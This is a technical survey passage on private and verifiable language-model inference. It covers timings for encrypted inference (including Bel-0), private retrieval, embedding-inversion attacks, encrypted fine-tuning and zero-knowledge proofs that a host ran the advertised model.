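| Version | Bootstraps per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Without optimization | 11,751 | 4,715 s |
| Skipping work that cannot affect the output | 10,023 | 4,059 s |
| Also combining values before bootstrapping | 2,535 | 1,331 s |
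| Also caching keys and values | 1,072 | 544 s |

The second step works because multiplying a query and a key gives each attention head one score, repeated over many slots. The host can put several scores into one ciphertext, bootstrap them together and spread them out again.

The cache does not speed up processing of the prompt, so the first token arrives after 4,630 seconds (1.29 hours). The host then produces 6.6 tokens an hour.

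All these runs used random weights. This doesn't affect the timings, because the host carries out the same operations whatever the weights are, but the runs cannot show whether a trained model would write good text. Kanpak and Unat compared the chosen tokens with those the same model chose without encryption. In three longer runs, 24 of 24, 16 of 16, and 5 of 8 tokens matched.

One kind of failure was traced to a single bootstrap inside softmax. Its error was much larger than the value computed next, which then had to be inverted. The host may also pick the wrong token when the two highest scores are close. In a full generation loop, all later tokens depend on that wrong token, and neither side can correct it along the way.

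### Public text before private text

A long prompt may also be only partly secret. The hospital might begin with general instructions and a published treatment guideline, and put the patient's details at the end. Park and colleagues process the public part without encryption, which gives the host an ordinary KV cache. The encrypted tokens then attend both to this cache and to one another. As long as the secret part comes last, it doesn't affect the public part, because tokens in this kind of model don't attend to later ones.

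Their implementation of Llama-2-7B accepts 4,096 tokens, of which the last 128 are encrypted. On eight RTX 4090 GPUs, processing the prompt takes 85 seconds and generating each token takes 33 seconds. Both figures are the time for one layer multiplied by 32, and neither includes the time to choose the token.

Adding GPUs speeds up generation much less than prompt processing, because a single token offers less work that can run in parallel. When Park and colleagues went from four GPUs to eight, the time for one layer of Llama-2-7B fell by 41% for the prompt but by only 13% for a generated token. AR-HE showed a similar pattern on a very small model, where using two or four GPUs instead of one cut the time per generated token by 11 to 13%.

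### The published timings side by side

The table lists the main systems that run without the client's help during a pass. The figures for THOR, NEXUS and Cerium are as quoted by Fan and colleagues and by Park and colleagues. Cerium spreads encrypted inference over many GPUs.

| System | Model | Hardware | Encrypted prompt | Quantity timed | Host chooses the next token under encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
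| THOR | BERT-base | One A100 | 128 tokens | Full pass: 602 s | No; BERT only classifies |
| NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | Four A100s | 8 tokens | Amortized time per token: 52 s | Yes, but does not feed it back |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s or eight B200s | 128 tokens | Prompt: 295 s or 134 s | No further tokens generated |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Prompt: 85 s; each new token: 33 s | No |
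| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Varies | Each new token: under 100 s | No |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 128 tokens | Prompt: 366 s | No |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small, random weights | One H100 | 32 tokens | Prompt: 4,630 s; each new token: 544 s | Yes |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | Up to 128 tokens | First token: under 5 s; each new token: 0.6 s | Yes |

These numbers cannot be ranked directly, because a pass over 128 tokens is a different task from producing one token with a cache, and NEXUS's figure is amortized. Hardware alone can more than halve the time, as the two figures for Cerium show. Model size also matters, though not in a simple way. A THOR-style layout took 602 seconds for BERT-base on an A100 and, in a different implementation, 1,652 seconds for the far larger Llama-3-8B on an H100.

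Some of the figures are also projections. Where Kanpak and Unat could compare their projections from the number of bootstraps with measurements, the projections were 3.5 to 27.4% too low. On that basis, they expect AR-HE to need at least 1,569 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. Cachemir's time for the same model is less than a fifteenth of that, but it excludes choosing the token and is for different encryption settings. For similar reasons, Fan and colleagues warn against calculating speedups from their own comparison table.

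The table's most informative comparison is between Cerium and Bel-0, which both ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on eight B200s with prompts of up to 128 tokens. Cerium took 134 seconds to process the prompt, while Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds.

### Bel-0

Belfort, a company that grew out of the COSIC cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium, released Bel-0 on November 30, 2026. Anyone can type a question into its web page, and the user's device encrypts the question. The host then runs all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B in CKKS with the model's original weights, at a stated security level of 128 bits. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the host also chooses each token under encryption.

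De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data and says it is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. AR-HE had run the complete text-generation loop eight weeks earlier, but on a much smaller model with random weights and at about one token every nine minutes. The tutorial by Lim and colleagues, from the same year, still described fully private text generation under homomorphic encryption as an open challenge.

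The launch announcement puts Bel-0's speed at about two tokens per second, and Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact figure of 1.7. At that rate, a 100-token summary takes about a minute. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for work that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarizing records overnight.

However, the hospital could not yet give Bel-0 many records to summarize. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. The encrypted KV cache has to stay in GPU memory and grows with every token, so Belfort chose a length that keeps it small. A longer text would have to be split over several ciphertexts, which would require redesigning the attention computation and adjusting its precision. Bel-0 also does not store previous exchanges, so a follow-up question would have to include the earlier conversation,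 which would soon exceed the limit.

Communication is a much smaller burden than in multiparty computation. A request adds about 0.5 megabytes of traffic, mostly the encrypted prompt, and streaming a 100-token answer raises this to about 1.4 megabytes. But the evaluation keys take up about 45 gigabytes for each secret key. A user with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need an hour to upload them, though only once.

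Belfort avoided storing a separate set for every visitor by giving all users of the preview the same secret key. It has also published the seed that generates this key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the demo can decrypt it. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the key is also stored on Belfort's own server, so the company could in principle read the conversations. The demo page suggests trying "a sensitive question" about subjects such as health or finance, but also warns against submitting real sensitive data.

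The encrypted computation works the same way if each user generates and keeps their own secret key instead of using a shared one, and Belfort reports that testers have run Bel-0 end to end with their own keys. Neither Belfort nor its cloud provider could then decrypt the text, though both would still see when a request arrives and how large it is. The hospital would have to trust the software on its own computer, which handles the unencrypted prompt and the key. It would also have to trust the host to run the right model, because Bel-0 provides no proof of correct computation.

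A few months before Bel-0's release, the survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, discussed earlier, put the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference at a factor of about 10,000. Faisal reports that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot, but that figure compares the speed of a single answer. The difference in cost is larger because Bel-0 serves only one user at a time, while eight B200s running an unencrypted model of this size could serve many. WIRED estimates the difference in cost at a factor of 600, according to 4Nieuws.

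## Retrieval and fine-tuning on encrypted data

A language model often needs information missing from the prompt, such as a treatment guideline or notes from a patient's earlier visits. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt. If another company hosts the collection, encrypting the model call doesn't protect the search. A query about drug interactions with HIV treatment would reveal to that company much of what the encrypted prompt hides.

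Modern search systems compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, usually with several hundred entries, so that the vectors of passages with similar meanings have a large inner product. If the query's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a guideline with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a parking notice with the vector (0.6, −0.8) scores 0. The hospital can compute the query's vector on its own machine, but it must encrypt the vector before sending it, because attackers can often reconstruct a text from its vector.

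### Fetching one record out of four

Private information retrieval lets a client fetch a record without revealing which one. Suppose a server holds the records 4, 7, 2 and 5, and the client wants the second. The inner product of the records with the selection vector (0, 1, 0, 0) is 7. The client encrypts each entry of this vector with the learning-with-errors scheme described earlier, here with the secret key (3, 5), a scale of 100 and the modulus 997:

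| Record | Selection entry | Error | Ciphertext: random part | Ciphertext: masked part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | (120, 45) | 586 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | (310, 88) | 472 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (57, 200) | 175 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | (400, 19) | 299 |

The server multiplies each ciphertext by its record and adds the results, which gives (776, 294) and 514. It would do the same arithmetic whichever record the client chose. The client computes 514 − (3·776 + 5·294) = −3,284, which is 704 modulo 997. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 7.

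The server has to process every record, because it could skip a record only if it knew the client didn't want it. The computation therefore grows with the size of the database, but the traffic can grow more slowly. If the server arranges N records in a square grid, the client needs to encrypt only √N selection entries, one per column, and gets back a column of √N records.

Preprocessing removes most of the remaining work. If the random parts are public and fixed, the server can calculate (776, 294) before any query arrives, then process only the masked parts for each query. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues) uses this technique from an earlier protocol, SimplePIR, and gives the server's work per query as about two 64-bit operations for each number in the database. With the random parts fixed, the client must use a new secret key for every query, because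 reusing one would reveal the difference between two selections, much as reusing a Beaver triple would.

### Private web search

Tiptoe searches 360 million web pages by putting the query's embedding in place of the 1 in the selection vector. The server groups similar pages into clusters, and the client stores each cluster's average vector so that it can pick the cluster nearest to its query. If there are three clusters and the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a client that picks the second cluster encrypts (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The server multiplies this vector by the embeddings of all the pages, but the client gets back scores only for the pages in its chosen cluster. The client then fetches the addresses of the best pages using private information retrieval.

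On 45 servers, a Tiptoe search took 2.7 seconds, used 145 core-seconds of computation, and cost about $0.003. It required 56.9 mebibytes of traffic, 42.2 of which the client and server exchanged before the user typed the query. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that Coeus, an earlier system with the same privacy guarantee, would need more than 900,000 core-seconds for a collection of this size. They also estimate that using secret shares with two servers that do not collude could reduce Tiptoe's traffic to about 1 mebibyte.

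Clustering makes Tiptoe's results worse. In tests on a smaller collection, the client chose the cluster with the best answer for only about 35% of queries, and for the rest it could not find that answer. The best result appeared at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a leading unprotected system and 6.7 for a classic keyword method. Tiptoe also handles exact strings such as phone numbers poorly, so a hospital could not rely on it to look up a product code. Its privacy guarantee holds even if the servers deviate from the protocol, but such servers could return false results.

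### Apple's search for landmarks

Apple uses private search in Enhanced Visual Search, a feature that lets people find landmarks in their photo library. A model on the phone picks out a possible landmark and computes an embedding, which the phone encrypts with BFV. To save computation, the phone also specifies which part of the database to search. The server scores only the landmarks in that part and returns the encrypted scores with the landmarks' names.

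The choice of part could reveal something about the photo, so the phone sends fake queries along with the real ones, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. This gives differential privacy, which limits how much one user's queries can affect what the server sees. It is a weaker guarantee than Tiptoe's. Apple states the limits as ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each photo library. One user's queries can therefore change the probability of any observation by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2, plus one in a million.

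Apple's description does not give the feature's database size, latency or traffic. The closest figures come from *Wally* (2024), in which Asi, Boemer and colleagues benchmarked the underlying protocol on 3.2 million documents. With 500,000 clients taking part at once, searching one cluster used 0.56 megabytes of traffic, while searching five used 2.6 megabytes and gave better results. They calculated that Tiptoe would use 17.4 megabytes on the same collection. Extrapolating from one processor core to 10,000, they estimate about 26,000 one-cluster searches per second for their protocol and 909 for Tiptoe.

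The clients spread their queries over a period of 20 seconds to two minutes, so the system suits labeling photos in the background better than answering a waiting user. The privacy guarantee also weakens with repeated use. Under the simplest bound, a client that takes part in ten such periods has ten times the ε. If the relay's operator colluded with the server, they could link queries to individual phones.

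### Searching an encrypted index

Tiptoe and Apple's feature hide the query, but the server can read the index. A hospital that stores patient records on rented machines needs to hide the records too. Homomorphic encryption could score encrypted documents against an encrypted query, but this requires multiplying encrypted values together, which is slower than multiplying encrypted values by unencrypted ones. *Compass*, by Zhu, Patel and colleagues, instead uses the server only for storage and has the client do all the comparisons.

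Compass links each record to similar ones in a graph. A search starts at a fixed record and moves to neighbors that are closer and closer to the query. Encryption alone would not make this safe, because the server could see which records the client fetches and when it returns to the same ones. Oblivious RAM hides this pattern. The server's storage forms a binary tree, and the client assigns each record to a random path from the root to a leaf, say path 3. To read the record, it does the following:

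1. It downloads and decrypts everything on path 3.
2. It assigns the record to a new random path, say path 6.
3. It encrypts the contents of path 3 again and writes them back, keeping any record that no longer fits there until it can place it elsewhere.

The next request for the same record reads path 6, so the server sees only unrelated random paths. The amount of data per access grows with the logarithm of the database's size, so the server does not have to process every record.

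Walking the graph one record at a time would take thousands of round trips. Compass reduces this to an average of 8 to 16 by storing small hints on the client that let it skip unpromising neighbors, and by fetching several likely records at once. In the preprint, searches of collections the size of one user's data took less than 0.1 seconds with client and server in the same region, and about a second between regions. Searching MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages, took 13 seconds between regions. Accuracy matched that of unencrypted search, and the client can detect tampering.

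Panther combines homomorphic encryption, secret sharing and garbled circuits on a single server. According to *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026), a Panther search of 10 million vectors takes 18 seconds and 284 megabytes. *Onyx* (2026) moves the client's side of oblivious RAM into trusted hardware at the server, which avoids round trips over the internet but requires trust in the chip.

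### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings can reveal information about the original text, though some services store them in place of text and treat them as harmless. Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). A later attack, vec2text, trains a language model to guess a text from its vector. It then embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector and corrects the guess, repeating these steps several times.

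In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to commercial embedding models. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions word for word, ignoring capitalization. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, so these rates cannot be applied to whole patient records, but they show that a stored vector can contain enough information to identify an exact sentence.

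Attackers also need less and less leaked data. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, an attack that needs no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. The attacker only has to be able to query the embedding model, which anyone can do if the model is commercial.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) lists two simple defenses: adding noise to the vectors and multiplying them all by a secret number. Noise can distort the search results. A secret multiplier leaves the direction of every vector unchanged, so if the embedding model always produces vectors of length one, an attacker can undo the scaling by dividing each vector by its length. *MESS* (Cui and Dinh, 2026) turns vectors into short binary codes, flips some bits at random and searches the altered codes directly. This avoids the overhead of homomorphic encryption and oblivious RAM, and the index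 is designed to limit the loss of accuracy.

### Why training is harder than inference

Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, for example so that its summaries follow the hospital's format. Each training step runs the model forward, then works backward through the layers to compute gradients, which measure how a change in each weight would affect the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights.

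The gradients depend on the private examples, so they must stay encrypted, and any weight updated with them becomes encrypted too. For example, if the host subtracts 0.1 times an encrypted gradient of 0.2 from a readable weight of 0.5, the new weight is an encrypted 0.48. Every later multiplication by that weight involves two encrypted values. Each update also builds on the previous one, so the host has to bootstrap the weights as well as the values passing through the model.

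The optimizer needs another awkward function. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. In simplified form, it changes the weight θ by

θ ← θ − η m / √(v + ε),

where η sets the size of the step and ε is a small constant. The host therefore has to approximate an inverse square root for every trained weight.

*HETAL* (Lee, Lee et al., 2024) limits encrypted training to new classification layers on top of a fixed model. Training under CKKS took 567 to 3,442 seconds on five datasets and was as accurate as unencrypted training. But this method cannot adapt the model's attention or feed-forward layers.

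### Low-rank adapters under encryption

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the inner layers with far fewer trained numbers. It leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B:

X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B.

The weight matrix W stays unencrypted, so in the product XW only the input X is encrypted. Of the weights, only the adapter matrices A and B need encryption. For a 768 × 768 matrix W and adapters of width 2, A and B together contain 3,072 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. The host multiplies X by A first, which leaves only two columns to multiply by B.

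Rho, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* on a two-layer BERT-style model with the Gaussian-kernel attention described earlier. Adapters reduced the number of ciphertexts holding trained weights from 368 to 15, and the optimizer's time from 253 to 10 seconds. A complete training step took 61 seconds on one GPU, compared with 424 seconds for training all the weights with ordinary softmax. One pass through the training data still took 7.1 hours for a task on recognizing paraphrases and 202 hours for a larger task on matching questions with answers.

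The host can read the original weights and knows the adapters' size, but the adapters stay encrypted under the client's key. The host can use them to answer that client's encrypted prompts, and only the client can decrypt the answers.

Across six language tasks, the encrypted model's average score was 0.662, compared with 0.707 for an ordinary model with all its weights trained. The same adapters and Gaussian kernels scored 0.677 without encryption, so encryption caused only part of the loss.

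*Felid* keeps this design but packs several training examples into each ciphertext and computes activation functions during bootstrapping. A step with 16 examples took 650.6 seconds on one H200 GPU, or about 41 seconds per example. *Felid* reports an eightfold speedup over its own reimplementation of the earlier method in an open-source library. The original used a proprietary library and took only 61 seconds per example on a consumer GPU, so the practical gain may be much smaller. With the Gaussian kernel, *Felid* averaged 0.746 on three tasks, slightly above the earlier system's 0.738.

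### Fine-tuning on secret shares

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses multiparty computation to fine-tune a larger model, the public RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and about 355 million weights. A data owner provides the examples, and a service provider owns the adapters, which are in the last eight layers. The data owner runs the first 16 layers on its own machine and splits the results into shares. The two parties then compute the rest of each training step on shares, using triples from a dealer.

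Earlier protocols hid the examples from the provider but showed the data owner some intermediate results. Xie and colleagues found that a data owner could use the internal vectors for one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A copy built from only the model's final scores agreed on about 94% if the data owner added public sentences to the batch. VeilTune therefore keeps every adapter-dependent value in shares until training ends.

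This protection requires a lot of traffic. The table shows the results for judging whether a film review is positive, with only 32 training sentences:

| Method | Trained part | Time | Traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on shares | All weights | 65.9 h | 67.4 TB | 85.4% |
| SecP-Tuning | A learned prompt | 8.8 h | 14.2 TB | 88.1% |
| VeilTune | Adapters | 2.5 h | 3.9 TB | 86.4% |

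The first two rows are published results from other hardware. SecP-Tuning avoids gradients by testing 20 candidate prompts at each step, for up to 400 steps. It was the most accurate method on this task, but over four tasks it averaged 76.9%, compared with 82.2% for VeilTune and 83.2% for the same adapters trained without protection. VeilTune's times come from a fast local network. On a 200-megabit-per-second network with a 40-millisecond round trip, the same training run would take 27.7 hours.

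Training also makes rare arithmetic errors more harmful. To save communication, each party truncates its own share after a multiplication, which occasionally fails because the shares wrap around, as described earlier. For a product x, the probability is only about |x|/2³¹, but a training step contains millions of truncations, and the optimizer carries a wrong value into all later steps. VeilTune looks for implausibly large gradients and computes a secret bit o, which is 1 if there are none. It then replaces each old value w with

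w + o(w′ − w),

where w′ is the proposed new value. If o is 0, nothing changes, and neither party learns that the protocol skipped the step. VeilTune skipped about 10% of the steps on the film reviews and half on a task with longer texts. Without skipping, accuracy on one reasoning task fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to chance.

### What the finished adapter contains

After training, VeilTune gives the provider the adapter in readable form. The security proof guarantees that the provider learns nothing about the examples beyond what the adapter reveals. Xie and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the finished adapter. If the adapter has memorized a patient's name, the provider may be able to extract it even though both parties followed the protocol.

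In Rho and colleagues' homomorphic design, the host cannot inspect the adapter because it never holds the decryption key. But if the hospital lets outside doctors use the adapted model and decrypts the answers for them, those answers could still reveal memorized details from the training records.

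## Proving which model produced an answer

Encryption and secret sharing can hide a patient's record, but the hospital still has to trust that the host ran the model it advertised. A host can save hardware by switching to a smaller model or by rounding the same model's weights to 4 bits. Honest mistakes can also change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that blocked the most likely tokens for weeks, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. It also cites a test of outside vendors of Kimi K2, an openly published model, in which some vendors' tool use was only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version.

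The hospital can rerun a prompt and compare the results only if the weights are public and it has the hardware.

### Committing to the weights

The model owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the owner cuts the weights into blocks, computes a short fingerprint of each, called a hash, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only the root remains. Nobody knows how to find two sets of weights with the same root. To reveal one block out of a million and prove it was part of the commitment, the owner sends the block and 20 neighboring hashes, which let anyone recompute the root.

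For each answer, the host then proves that it knows weights θ that match the published commitment, and that running the model with θ on prompt x gives answer y. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts the soundness error, a cheating host's chance of proving a false statement, at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model. Zero knowledge means that a simulator could produce a convincing imitation of the proof from the commitment, the prompt and the answer alone, so the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what those three already reveal. The model's architecture usually remains public.

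A host that makes the proof can still read the patient's record, but it can hide the record from outside checkers by publishing only a commitment to the prompt. A regulator could then confirm, without reading the record, that the approved model handled it.

### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of the computation to prove consists of matrix products. The sumcheck protocol lets the hospital check a product without redoing it. Suppose A holds the values for two tokens, B holds secret weights, and the host claims that their product is C:

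| Matrix | Row 0 | Row 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| B | (5, 6) | (7, 8) |
| C | (19, 22) | (43, 50) |

The arithmetic is modulo 101, but the numbers below are left unreduced to make them easier to follow.

1. The hospital picks a random row and column, say row 3 and column 2. The matrices have no such row or column, but the straight line through rows 0 and 1 extends to row r as (1 − r) × row 0 + r × row 1. Row 3 of C is therefore (91, 106), and its entry in column 2 is −91 + 2 × 106 = 121.
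2. Row 3 of A is (7, 8) and column 2 of B is (7, 9), so the host has to show that 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121. It sends the polynomial (7 + z)(7 + 2z), multiplied out as 49 + 21z + 2z². The hospital checks that its values at z = 0 and z = 1, which are 49 and 72, add up to 121.
3. The hospital picks a random z, say 5, where the polynomial equals 204. The host now has to show that the two factors are 12 and 17 at this point, and the hospital checks that 12 × 17 = 204.

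If the host changed the 50 in C to 51, the first step would give 127 instead of 121. The host would then have to send a different polynomial in the second step, and two different quadratics agree for at most two values of z. Across both random choices, the probability that the change would go undetected is at most 4 in 101. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this probability is negligible.

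Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms in the sum, so the example needs one round and a row of 4,096 numbers needs 12.

The hospital still has to check the 12 and the 17. The 17 comes from the weights, so the host opens its polynomial commitment at that point, which proves the polynomial's value there without revealing the rest. The 12 comes from A, the output of the previous layer, so it becomes the next claim to prove. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parties work backward in this way from the answer to the prompt, a technique called GKR.

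To make this practical, the host can generate the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the hospital doesn't have to be online. This is safe only if the hash covers every earlier message, and some of the flaws discussed later come from getting this wrong. The host must also mask values such as 12 and 17, because they are combinations of secret numbers. It adds a random polynomial that is zero at the position of every real matrix entry, so the entries stay the same while the opened values look random.

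### Lookup arguments for softmax and activations

Division is easy to prove, although it is one of the hardest operations under homomorphic encryption. The host computes c = a/b as usual, then proves that a = b × c. For exponentials and activation functions, it proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

A small table for 10e⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers, contains the pairs (0, 10), (1, 4) and (2, 1). Suppose the host looks up the inputs 1, 1 and 2. One common method works as follows:

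1. The host commits to its pairs and to the number of times it used each table row, here 0, 2 and 1.
2. A random number, say 10, folds each pair (x, y) into x + 10y. The table becomes 100, 41 and 12, and the host's pairs become 41, 41 and 12.
3. At another random number β, the host proves that

1/(β − 41) + 1/(β − 41) + 1/(β − 12) = 2/(β − 41) + 1/(β − 12).

The left side has one term per lookup, and the right side has one term per table row used. If the host claimed an output of 5 for the input 1, the left side would contain 1/(β − 51), which no table row could match. The hospital can use sumcheck to check both sums instead of adding up the terms itself.

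Proving time depends on both the number of lookups and the size of the table. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) measured this for GPT-2 Small with DeepProve, an open-source system that draws on the earlier systems zkLLM and zkGPT. With 16-bit tables, which have 65,536 rows, a proof took 102.65 seconds. Cutting the tables to 256 rows left the time almost unchanged, at 104.75 seconds, because the number of lookups stayed the same. Enlarging them to 16.8 million rows raised the time to 265.54 seconds.

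### Turning the model into whole numbers

Proof systems compute with whole numbers modulo a prime, so the owner has to quantize the model by scaling and rounding its values to integers. Proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic is possible but extremely slow. For the weight-matrix products in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, with a single token, Yoon and colleagues measured a proving time of 95.46 seconds with 16-bit integers and estimated 33.87 hours with floating-point numbers, based on tests of a few columns. Even with integers, proving these products for all 48 layers would take about 76 minutes, excluding attention scores, softmax and activations.

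Rounding can also make a model much worse. In the nine models studied, rounding weights to 8 bits raised perplexity by at most about 20%, but rounding activations (the values passed between layers) to 8 bits raised it more than tenfold in most cases. Most models needed 12 or 14 bits for their activations.

Lookup tables caused an even larger failure. In one normalization step of Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighboring entries of a 16-bit table were almost 1 apart. Two thirds of the inputs fell on the entry for zero. With 16-bit tables throughout, perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. Using 24-bit tables for normalization alone returned it to normal.

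A proof covers the quantized model, whose answers can differ from those of the original. A hospital that tested the original would therefore have to test the quantized version too.

### Measured proving times

The first three rows of the table are measurements, and the last is a projection. For *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran zkLLM on their own machine but took its proof size from the original zkLLM paper. Sanjaya and colleagues measured both zkGPT and their own system, zkComposer.

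| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One RTX 3090 GPU | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 processor cores | 148 s | 109 KB | 0.33 s |
| zkComposer (2026) | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 processor cores | 31 s | 269 KB | 0.27 s |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 Small | GPU, projected | 14 min | 83 KB | 6 min on one thread |

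Times from different papers are hard to compare. Wang quotes the zkGPT paper's figure of 21.8 seconds, about a seventh of the time that Sanjaya and colleagues measured for zkGPT on a larger machine. NanoZK's projection extends well beyond its tests. The largest complete layer that Wang proved was 128 numbers wide and took 94 seconds on a processor, while GPT-2 Small is 768 wide.

Proving Llama-3-8B inference with zkPyTorch, a compiler that turns ordinary model code into provable form, reportedly takes 150 seconds per token, so a 100-token summary would take more than four hours. Karvonen and colleagues cite a much longer estimate for zkLLM with Llama-2-13B. One pass takes 803 seconds to prove, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if every token needed a separate proof. In principle, the host could instead prove a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer, since a transformer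 can process all the tokens of a known text together, but a longer text needs a larger proof computation.

### Threads, memory and separate proofs

GPT-2's answer in the zkGPT test took 0.095 seconds to compute, and proving it took about 1,560 times as long. Adding processor cores barely reduces the proving time, which was 160.5 seconds with 16 threads and 147.7 seconds with 192. The prover works through tables far too large for the processor's fast memory, so extra threads mostly wait for data. The hashing that replaces the hospital's random choices also forces the prover to finish one layer before starting the next.

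Memory also limits these proofs. zkGPT used 240.5 gigabytes of memory for 64 tokens and 532.4 gigabytes for 256. Yoon and colleagues found that a full proof of their largest models required too much memory.

zkComposer splits the proof at layer boundaries. The host first runs the model and commits to the values at each boundary. It can then prove all the parts at the same time. Two neighboring parts open the same commitment, so the output of one has to equal the input of the next. With 12 parts of 16 threads each, the time fell to 30.6 seconds, but total memory remained at 211 gigabytes. Proving the parts one after another reduced memory to 31.9 gigabytes and took 288.5 seconds. Smaller pieces are not always better. Splitting the 64 tokens into two groups as well, for 24 parts in total, raised the parallel time to 43.3 seconds because each extra boundary needs its own commitments and openings.

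NanoZK also links separate layer proofs through commitments. An auditor could save time by checking only some of the proofs, but this provides no protection against tampering in the unchecked layers. The auditor must choose which layers to check after the host has committed to all the boundary values. Otherwise, the host could tamper only with layers it knows won't be checked.

### Opening a few activations at random

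Anchuri and colleagues test a small random part of the computation instead of proving all of it. The host runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over all the activations and sends the root to the hospital. The hospital picks a random neuron in the output layer. The host opens that neuron's value, the values feeding into it and the weights between them, so the hospital can redo that calculation. The hospital then randomly picks one of the neurons that fed into the one it just checked, and repeats the process until it reaches the prompt.

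Checking a single random neuron would miss many substitutions, because similar models differ mostly in their later layers. In a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.267 in the last. Checking a path of neurons from output to input always includes the later layers.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The opened activations are 3.14 megabytes, not counting the Merkle hashes, so the proof is much larger than zkLLM's. It also reveals activations and weights, so the method is unsuitable for a secret model unless the owner adds further protection.

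The method assumes that a cheating host runs a noticeably different model and that the differences appear along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that would pass the test. None of their attempts on Llama-2-7B succeeded in about 3.5 million path checks, but this rules out only the attacks they tried. A host that alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096 would escape detection on a single path at least 4,095 times out of 4,096. The hospital would need to check about 2,840 independent paths for an even chance of catching it. Security against arbitrary cheating therefore remains an open problem for language models.

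Repeated checks and penalties make weak tests more useful against a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model, because every request risks exposure. They help less against a host that wants to falsify one particular diagnosis, because it has to avoid detection only once.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol that uses two hosts and assumes at least one is honest. If the hosts' answers differ, the hosts compare commitments to find the first step where they disagree, halving the range each time. The hospital then has to check only that step.

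### Rerunning the model and allowing for noise

A checker with access to the weights can rerun the model, but its output often won't match the host's exactly, even when the host is honest. Floating-point sums round differently depending on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

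Token-DiFR measures how far each token departs from the expected choice. Many services pick tokens by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. If the host and the checker share the random seed, they add the same noise. A token's divergence is the gap between its total and the highest total, as calculated by the checker. For example, if the checker gets totals of 2.4, 2.1 and −0.1 for three tokens, their divergences are 0, 0.3 and 2.5. Rounding differences occasionally produce a small divergence, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones.

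More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The checker could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly by averaging over 300 tokens. It can process a finished answer in one pass, with three to five times the throughput of generation.

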